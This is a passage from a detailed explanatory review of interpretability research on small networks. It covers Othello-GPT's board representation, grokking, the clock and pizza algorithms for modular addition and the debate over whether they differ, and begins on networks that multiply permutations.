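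The neurons therefore do something close to what their rules describe, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Some of these squares may also have been legal along a third line. The researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry flips across the board from move to move, which local rules do not describe.

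### Is it a world model?

People who disagree about whether a network like this has a "world model" mostly accept the same experiments but differ over what the term requires. Chawla and colleagues define a world model modestly, as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets this definition, however the network computes it.

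Mitchell sets a stricter standard for a world model, which she says should be causal, abstract and easy for the system to use, rather than a large set of statistical associations. She accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal, and says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear-probe results and failed. But if the bag-of-heuristics account is right, she thinks the network is more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system). On that account, its predictions are mostly accurate, but its rules are specific to this version of Othello and would not carry over to a 10 × 10 board.

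The 10 × 10 board is an awkward test because the network has only 60 symbols and cannot receive a move outside its own board. The large number of rules is also weak evidence against a world model. An ordinary program might check legality with a short loop over squares and directions, but doing all the checks at once, as a layer of neurons does, would turn that loop into a list of 960 patterns. The rule about A4 is better evidence for Mitchell's view, because it is a guess that often works and would not appear in any accurate implementation of the rules of Othello.

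Chawla and colleagues have some evidence that the board representation, at least, is abstract. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a rotation. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68. In another network, trained on Othello and a variant with a different flipping rule, editing the board in one game worked almost as well with the other game's directions as with its own. The representation is therefore not tied to particular symbols or to one flipping rule. The rules the network uses to fill it in could still be as local as Lin and co-authors describe.

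Sceptics also have evidence from behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether networks predict the same moves after different openings that lead to the same board. A network trained on championship games did badly, but the one trained on random games, which Nanda, Lin and the others studied, recovered more of the game's structure.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave their own Othello networks small new tasks in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network learns in terms of boards, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did so 70% of the time, and an untrained one 71%. When they trained a Mamba network, which has a different design, to output the full board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal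 moves as the correct one. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

This result is evidence against the expectation that a world model helps with new tasks. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board when it predicts moves, because the experiment measures what networks learn from further training.

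Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model can track the state of a world and rely on crude heuristics at the same time. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly accepts that Othello-GPT has a world model, but notes that its predictions also use brittle heuristics and treats such a model as only a partial explanation of behaviour. This position best fits the late-game results, in which the network responds to edits of its internal board even though it often has the right moves before it has finished working out the board.

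## How do small networks add numbers that wrap around?

Othello-GPT relies on so many small rules that nobody has written out its algorithm in full. Modular addition is a much smaller task, and researchers have written formulas that predict a network's logit for every possible answer. Later in 2023, another group trained a nearly identical network that did not fit the first of these, the clock algorithm, which had seemed to be a complete explanation early that year.

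Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number *p*, the modulus. With *p* = 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers and has to output their sum, but each number is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 follows 7. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used this set-up and pointed out that, for the network, adding modulo 96 is the same task as multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97, because renaming the symbols turns one table of answers into the other.

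A person would probably add the numbers and subtract *p* if the total was *p* or more. The network starts with no information about the numbers' sizes, so this method is not an obvious one for it to learn. It could also memorise the addition table.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on part of the table for a modulus of 97 and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training examples but got the others wrong. Researchers usually stop training at that point, but according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to end the run. As training continued, the network became accurate on pairs it had not been trained on. In one run on modular division, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up. The team named this delayed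 jump "grokking".

Power and colleagues plotted the weights of a trained network's output layer and found that the numbers formed a circle. They did not work out how the network used the circle.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied that question in an even simpler network, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It learned to add modulo 113 from inputs of the form "a b =". It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and grokked after about 10,000 passes through that training set.

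### The clock algorithm

The algorithm places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 360 × *k*/*p* degrees and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. A full turn takes *p*/*k* steps. With *k* = 1 and *p* = 12, this is an ordinary clock face, with 30 degrees between neighbours. With a larger *k*, the numbers go around the circle *k* times, so neighbours usually land further apart.

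The clock algorithm adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. Turn *a* into the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and *b* into the point (cos *wb*, sin *wb*).
2. Add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*, and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* × cos *wb* + cos *wa* × sin *wb*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the logit cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × sin *wc*, which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

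A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the logit is highest at the right answer.

To add 8 + 6 modulo 12, start with 8 at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 at 180 degrees, the point (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87) × (−1) + (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the dial.

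Steps 1 and 3 are easy for a transformer. The embedding in step 1 is a lookup table, so it can hold any coordinates, and the logits in step 3 are weighted sums of two numbers produced by step 2. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which no weighted sum can do.

An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies from a position by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention to the first number rose and fell as a wave in *a* and *b*. Two of the four heads copied waves of the same frequency, so their output contained the needed products. The MLP neurons also did some of the multiplying. Each neuron applies a rule called ReLU, which outputs the neuron's weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bend at zero is enough to produce an approximate product.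 Nanda called this use of ReLU "very surprising" in his earlier blog post on the project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

### Why the network uses several circles

On a 12-hour dial, the right answer gets a logit of 1 and its neighbours get 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the gap almost disappears. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn.

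The network solves this problem by adding up the logits from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer off by 8 scores high at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer off by 16 scores high at frequencies 14 and 35, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5, the answer off by 8 about 1.4, and the answer off by 16 about 2.6.

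The particular frequencies don't seem to matter. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, but each with a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, attributes the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights.

### Evidence for the clock

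Nanda has called the algorithm "unexpected", and the researchers did not start out looking for it. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that the activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs changed. This suggested a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies for a modulus of 113, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

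Nanda and colleagues then fitted a sum of five waves, each of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), to all 1.4 million logits. The sum explained 95% of their variance. When they replaced the network's logits with this sum, its test loss (the penalty for putting probability on wrong answers) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise for this task.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. The team also removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sine and cosine for the five frequencies. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

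These results are strong evidence of which quantities the network computes, but weaker evidence of how it computes them. The team showed that the products are present after the MLP layer, but *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that how the MLP computes them was still unexplained. Still, the clock became the standard account of modular addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed a version of it for language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

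The five frequencies also helped to explain grokking, in which a sudden change in behaviour followed a long, gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies from the logits at earlier stages of training and measured how much worse the network did on its *training* examples. During the first 1,400 passes the network did not depend on them, so it must have been memorising. Removing them then did steadily more damage until about pass 9,400, although the network was still failing on new pairs. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

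The probable cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights a little during training. The clock needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it once it works. The team's networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, although the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Barez and colleagues report that later work treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, and correctly predicted from this that a network can also "ungrok", or lose its general solution.

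### A network without the multiplication

The clock needs multiplication, and attention seemed the natural place for it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore tried a network in which attention cannot multiply. They trained two transformers with one layer each on addition modulo 59. Model B is a standard transformer much like Nanda's. Model A is the same except that its attention is constant, so every head gives both numbers the same fixed weight whatever they are. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels. Everywhere else Model A is the pizza network and Model B the clock network.)

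With constant attention, the heads can do little more than add the two embeddings. Model A still learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings formed circles just as Model B's did. Anyone who looked only at the embeddings would have concluded that both networks used the clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues found that two predictions of the clock fail for Model A, one of which concerns gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding describes how the logit would change if each number in that embedding moved slightly. The clock multiplies the coordinates of *a* and *b*, so the effect of moving either point depends on where the other is. For the sum 8 + 6 = 2, the gradients for 8 and 6 point in directions 60 degrees apart. If a network treats the two embeddings symmetrically, the two gradients are the same.

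The researchers measured this "gradient symmetry" by averaging the cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of two inputs and an answer. The average was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

The result for Model A follows almost directly from its design, since a network that receives only the sum of two embeddings can hardly treat them differently. This result rules out the clock's way of multiplying but does not show what the network does instead. The 33% similarity for Model B suggests that it is not a pure clock either. For an ideal clock, the angle between the gradients depends on *a* − *b*, and the similarity averages about zero over all pairs.

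The other prediction of the clock algorithm is that the logit of the correct answer is cos 0 = 1 for every pair of inputs. In Model A, this logit varied a great deal with *a* − *b*. Pairs that were the same distance apart got about the same logit, whatever their sum. Model B showed no such pattern.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and trigonometry gives its position exactly:

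average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second part of this formula is a direction whose angle is half that of the sum. The first part is a number that sets how far the average lies from the centre. If it is negative, the average lies on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre.

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their averages on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 8 + 6 and 7 + 7 all sum to 2, and their averages lie on the line from 1 to 7. Pairs that sum to 3 lie on a line 15 degrees further round. The twelve possible sums give twelve lines, and each line runs down the middle of two opposite slices of the disc. To find the sum, the network only has to identify which pair of slices the average is in.

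It can do so by doubling the average's angle. Opposite ends of a line are 180 degrees apart, and doubling turns this into a full turn, so both ends give the same answer. This is the same sum under both algorithms:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Points for 8 and 6 | (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) |
| Combining them | 240° + 180° = 420°, the same as 60° | average (−0.75, −0.43), at 210° |
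| Reading off the sum | 60° is the position of 2 | 2 × 210° = 420°, the same as 60°, the position of 2 |
| Logit of 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Logits of 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The pizza's logits are smaller because they are multiplied by the distance from the centre, giving |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 8 and 6, which are two hours apart, the extra factor is cos 30° = 0.87. The extra factor would explain why Model A's correct logits depend on *a* − *b*.

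Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, without multiplication. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. For the average of 8 and 6, this gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same subtraction on axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61 as a stand-in for the sine. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest answer is 2, at 60 degrees.

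Real networks use many more neurons and get a better approximation, and Yip and colleagues worked out how. Each neuron corresponds to a direction on the disc. It fires more strongly the further the average lies in that direction, and it raises the logits of answers around *twice* its angle. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum of their contributions approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle of the area under a curve. That integral equals exactly two thirds of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the wave the network needs. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

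### Opposite points

The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are directly opposite, so their average is the centre of the disc. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 0), but the network gets the same point for all three and cannot distinguish them.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for pairs that are nearly opposite the factor is about 0.03, so the correct answer barely stands out from the others.

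Using several circles also helps here, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite at frequency 3, where their factor is 0.03, but at frequency 17 their factor is 0.93.

Zhong and colleagues also found three additional circles, one for each main circle, that seem to serve only to handle opposite points. On each of them, the numbers go around twice as fast. On a 12-hour dial at double speed, 1 and 7 both land at 60 degrees, so their average is no longer at the centre. The network then favours the number opposite that point on the original dial, at 240 degrees, which is the correct answer, 8.

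The researchers thought these circles mattered little by the end of training, because removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Yip and colleagues give the circles a larger role. They had noticed that the logits of supposed pizza networks, taken as a whole, were closer to the clock's formula than to the pizza's, and they attributed this to the double-speed frequencies. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the extra circle counts 0.4 times as much as the main one, the logit of the correct answer varies only between 0.4 and about 0.7, compared with between 0 and 1 for the main circle alone. So a network can use the pizza's method and still have logits that look somewhat like a clock's.

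### Testing the two formulas

To compare the formulas without this interference, Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles by replacing Model A's embeddings with a version that kept only two principal components, which form one circle. They ran the rest of the network unchanged and checked how well each formula predicted all 205,379 logits.

| Circle kept in Model A | Variance explained by clock formula | Variance explained by pizza formula |
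|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

A network that followed the pizza formula exactly would still score about 80% on the clock formula, because the two formulas contain the same wave and differ only in the extra factor. The clock formula's score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that it is three quarters right. The pizza formula's score of 99% leaves very little unexplained, at least for one circle at a time.

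Model A's isolated circles also fail where the pizza algorithm should fail. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, it got 91.4%. Model B got 100% with three circles, and the accuracy of its isolated circles did not depend on *a* − *b*. This pattern is better evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm than the fit to the logits, because the algorithm predicts *which* sums Model A will get wrong with a single circle.

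The correct logits from Model B's isolated circles varied with *a* + *b*, which was surprising because the clock formula predicts no variation. The researchers guess that the network adds the angles accurately but reads off the answer imperfectly when it has only one circle.

To sort many networks automatically, the team defined a second measure, "distance irrelevance". They take all pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, compute the standard deviation of their correct logits, average this over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference between the inputs almost fully determines the correct logit, as in the pizza, while a value near 1 means it has almost no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The researchers treat values below about 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher ones as typical of clocks. Where the two measures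 conflict, they use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetry to rule out a clock.

### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues introduced an "attention rate" that mixes constant and ordinary attention, from 0 (fully constant, as in Model A) to 1 (fully ordinary, as in Model B), and trained many networks at random rates.

Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with high rates mostly learned the clock algorithm. The change was fairly abrupt. The researchers also varied the width of the networks from 32 to 512 and found that wider ones needed a higher attention rate before the clock algorithm became more common. They think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each head's attention to a position is still only a single number, so attention becomes less important.

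The type of attention influences whether a network learns a clock or a pizza, but doesn't fully determine it. After several attempts, the team trained a network with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that counted as a pizza on both measures, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The team also thought some networks might be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

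The two algorithms also cover only a minority of the networks. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, 34.31% had embeddings that formed clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions, which the team left for later study. When a simple network without attention received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, it was less likely to form circles, and its correct logits depended very little on the distance between the inputs.

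Researchers concluded in 2023 that the clock correctly describes some networks, but that a small change in design can lead to a different algorithm for the same task, sometimes one that nobody has identified. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that both algorithms have the circle, but "how they leverage these sines and cosines are different". In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued instead that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

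## Are the clock and the pizza really two algorithms?

The answer matters beyond modular addition because it bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can learn about many networks by studying one. The clock and the pizza looked like a counterexample because Zhong and colleagues had trained two almost identical networks on the same task and found different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if small networks vary this much, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task.

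Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers defend the hypothesis. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that all these networks follow one general strategy. The later paper, by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, argued that clock and pizza networks also have the same internal geometry.

### Simple neurons

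Both papers rely on a formula for the neurons in the first MLP layer. Before it applies ReLU, a "simple neuron" computes

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

Here θa and θb are the angles of *a* and *b* on the circle for one frequency, and φ and φ′ are fixed angles, called the neuron's phases. The neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. Nanda and colleagues had described these neurons with products of waves, such as cos θa × cos θb, which attention would have to compute first. In a network of simple neurons, the multiplying has to happen later, through ReLU.

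A simple neuron's output also follows a rule. If the neuron responds most to *a* = 8 and *b* = 6 on a 12-hour dial, it raises the logit of 2 the most, because 8 + 6 is 2 on that dial.

McCracken and colleagues tested the formula on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. It fitted the first layer very well, and in most settings the networks kept their accuracy when fitted waves replaced the real neurons. But in deeper transformers, some neurons after the first layer contain terms like cos(θa + θb), alone or mixed with simple waves.

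Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs without learned embeddings and found input weights close to square waves rather than cosines. A square wave jumps between one positive and one negative value. The output rule still held almost perfectly. It even held in networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong, which got only 0.4% of new sums right. When Swaroop rebuilt those networks from ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%.

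### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. Any number from 0 to 11 is then the only one with its particular pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. This allows someone to compute 8 + 6 modulo 12 in two easier parts:

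- Modulo 3, 8 leaves 2 and 6 leaves 0, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
- Modulo 4, 8 leaves 0 and 6 leaves 2, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 6 or 10.

Only 2 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. On some circles, all the numbers in a coset land on the same point. On a 12-hour dial with frequency 4, each number is 120 degrees beyond the one before it, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 land together. With frequency 3, the steps are 90 degrees, so 2, 6 and 10 land together. A neuron that responds to one of these points responds equally to the whole coset.

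The researchers first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus has suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide 66, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. Exact cosets also can't explain how networks handle a prime modulus, which has no suitable factors.

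They therefore defined an *approximate* coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on a circle, though not at the same point. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so the nearest ones to 50 are 42 and 58, followed by 34 and 66. The neighbours of 50 are different on a circle with another frequency. Only the right answer therefore scores near the maximum on every circle, much as only 2 was on both lists.

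This also explains why a few circles are enough. Suppose a network uses *m* random frequencies for modulus *n*, and each contributes a cosine to the logits, so that the right answer scores *m*. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of one tenth (ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.1) when the modulus is 113, and 12 are enough when it is 1,000,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. The number of frequencies in trained clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs also closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which learn about *n*/2 frequencies. The researchers do not know why these MLPs differ.

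The approximate-coset account covers both the clock and the pizza partly because it is so broad. A cosine is positive on half of its circle, so an approximate coset can contain 57 of the 113 numbers. The researchers note that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The clock and pizza accounts already included several circles whose logits are summed. The Chinese Remainder Theorem therefore describes something the two have in common, but it doesn't show that they perform the same steps on each circle.

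### Disc or torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at those steps directly in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, recorded their values before ReLU for every pair of inputs, and applied principal component analysis to each group.

In both networks, the points for the pairs formed a filled disc, and two components explained more than 99% of the variance. The pizza algorithm produces this disc by placing each pair at the average of its two numbers' points. The clock algorithm would instead produce a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

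The phases of the neurons explain the disc. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the formula for a simple neuron becomes

(cos θa + cos θb) × cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) × sin φ

Every neuron then depends on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the average. If φ and φ′ differ and vary independently, the neurons depend on four separate numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for *a* and another for *b*.

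Every pair (*a*, *b*) has its own point on the torus. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* flattens the torus into the disc, where all opposite pairs share the centre.

Neither arrangement gives the clock's circle, which would require products before the MLP layer. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron most active. If a neuron's phases are equal, that pair has *a* = *b*. With both constant and ordinary attention, most neurons were at or near the line *a* = *b*. In MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side, the neurons were widely scattered, and those networks formed a torus. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side MLPs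 by 0.17 or more.

The match is only approximate. Neurons in networks with ordinary attention spread somewhat further from the line, and a few also contain the kind of term the clock algorithm needs. The researchers describe attention here as a weak source of nonlinearity.

### How ReLU doubles the angle

On a disc, the MLP layer still has to double each point's angle, which it does through the approximate integral Yip and colleagues worked out. The doubling comes from ReLU, which equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. For a wave cos *t*, the *x* part has opposite signs on opposite sides of the circle, so it cancels out when summed over neurons with evenly spaced phases. The |*x*| part is the same on opposite sides, so it repeats twice per turn. In the main network they studied, the sum over real neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3–5%. From the weights alone, without running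 the network on every pair of inputs, they could also guarantee an error below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. That guarantee is loose, but it shows the integral describes how the layer works, not just its outputs on tested examples.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by the operation each requires, multiplication for the clock and absolute value for the pizza. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* makes this distinction look less important. It describes a network trained with ReLU on the sum of two embeddings, then tested with other functions in place of ReLU, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*| or *x*², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with *x* or *x*³. Squaring a sum multiplies its parts, since (*a* + *b*)² contains 2*ab*, so the same weights work with either absolute value or multiplication.

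### What happens to the measured differences?

The logits are a poor guide to the algorithm, because double-speed circles can make a pizza network's logits look like a clock's. In one network with constant attention, Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%. When they kept only the contribution of the |*x*| part of ReLU, the clock formula explained 85% and the pizza formula 99%.

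The gradient evidence that the networks differ is harder to dismiss. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both of the 2023 measures, using every combination of inputs and answer for gradient symmetry instead of a random 100. They emphasise that networks with constant and ordinary attention overlapped on both measures. But in their tables they rate the gap in gradient symmetry as "very strong", and the gap in distance irrelevance is smaller.

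Their explanation is that the two measures mostly detect whether φ and φ′ differ:

| Design | First-layer geometry | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, embeddings added | disc | high | low |
| Constant attention ("pizza") | disc | fairly high | fairly low |
| Ordinary attention ("clock") | mostly disc | wide range | wide range |
| MLP, embeddings side by side | torus | low | high |

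The last row is the best evidence for this explanation, because these MLPs have no attention but still get the scores that were supposed to identify a clock.

### The case for one algorithm and the case for two

The best argument that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm is that the published clock network has the same disc as the pizza network, made of the same kind of neurons. Both networks then use ReLU to recover the sum and add up the logits from a few circles. The main evidence for a separate clock came from measures that also give clock-like scores to networks without attention.

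Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, propose a reason that circles appear in so many designs. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that the output weights for 97 answers will spread out over 96 dimensions, as far apart as possible. They calculate that this extra separation improves the loss by only a limited amount, while the weight decay penalty for it grows with the number of answers, so a circle is the better compromise. On their account, the output weights form a circle first and the embeddings follow. But their proof assumes a single plane, and most of the networks discussed here use several circles.

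The best argument for two algorithms is an experiment by Zhong and colleagues. When they left only a single circle in each network, the pizza network failed on pairs of nearly opposite points, but the clock network did no worse on those pairs than on others. The disc does not explain the clock network's result, because a network that had only a disc should fail on those pairs too.

The clock network must have some other way to tell these pairs apart, and the few neurons with clock-like terms are a plausible candidate. They may account for less than 1% of the variance, and so barely show up in a principal component analysis, but still determine the answer near the centre of the disc, where the main signal almost vanishes. Removing only the clock-like terms and then testing opposite points on a single circle would help settle this.

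Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy, and compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. Zhong and colleagues use it for the steps that turn two points on one circle into logits. Both uses are reasonable, but a broad enough description can make almost any two methods for the same task look the same.

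*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail and counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva tested a similarity measure on networks built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The networks used six methods, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two methods can therefore differ in detail and still belong to the same family.

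The clock and the pizza are probably related in this way. They share a strategy and most of their first-layer geometry, but they respond differently when researchers remove all but one circle. The 2023 description of the clock needs correcting at either level, because it attributes the multiplication to attention when most of it happens in the MLP layer.

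## How did networks that multiply permutations get three explanations?

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks that involve combining two members of a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another member and each has an inverse that undoes it. "Add 5, modulo 12" is a member of one such group. The order of two additions makes no difference, but order matters in most groups, and permutations (rearrangements) are the standard example. Three teams have studied small networks of nearly the same design that multiply permutations, and each team explained them differently.

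### Permutations and cosets

Suppose three cards lie in places 1, 2 and 3. The permutation *s* swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and *r* swaps the cards in places 2 and 3. The product *sr* means "do *r*, then *s*", so it moves the card in place 3 to place 2 and then to place 1. The product *rs* does *s* first, which leaves that card in place 3, and then *r* moves it to place 2.

A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products and inverses stay within the set. For example, *s* and "do nothing" form a subgroup, and they are the only two permutations that leave the card in place 3 where it is. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Doing *r* after each of the two gives *r* and *rs*, which are exactly the permutations that move a card from place 3 to place 2. Doing *r* before each of them gives *r* and *sr*, which are exactly those that move a card from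 place 2 to place 3. If we know that a permutation is in one of these cosets, we therefore know where it moves one card, but not where it moves the others.

The 120 permutations of five cards form the group S5. The 24 that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset of one subgroup. Another subgroup consists of the 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps. The other 60 are odd. Products of permutations follow the same rule as sums of even and odd numbers, so the product of two odd permutations is even.

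### Permutations as matrices

A matrix representation of a group assigns each member a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two members' grids gives the grid of their product. S5 has a 5 × 5 version in which row *i*, column *j* contains a 1 if the permutation moves a card from place *j* to place *i*, and a 0 otherwise. It also has a 1 × 1 version, the sign, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

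Representations that do not split into smaller ones are called irreducible, and S5 has seven of them. One, the "standard" representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. It is the 5 × 5 representation after removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, which no permutation changes. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and each frequency of the clock algorithm is a separate representation.

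### The representation account

All three teams used a network without attention. The S5 network looks up 256 numbers for the left permutation and 256 for the right one, and feeds them to a layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right permutation, then applies ReLU. The neurons' outputs determine 120 logits. The networks trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and grokked.

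Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network generalises the clock algorithm to any group. To multiply *a* and *b*, it would take three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c*, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit.

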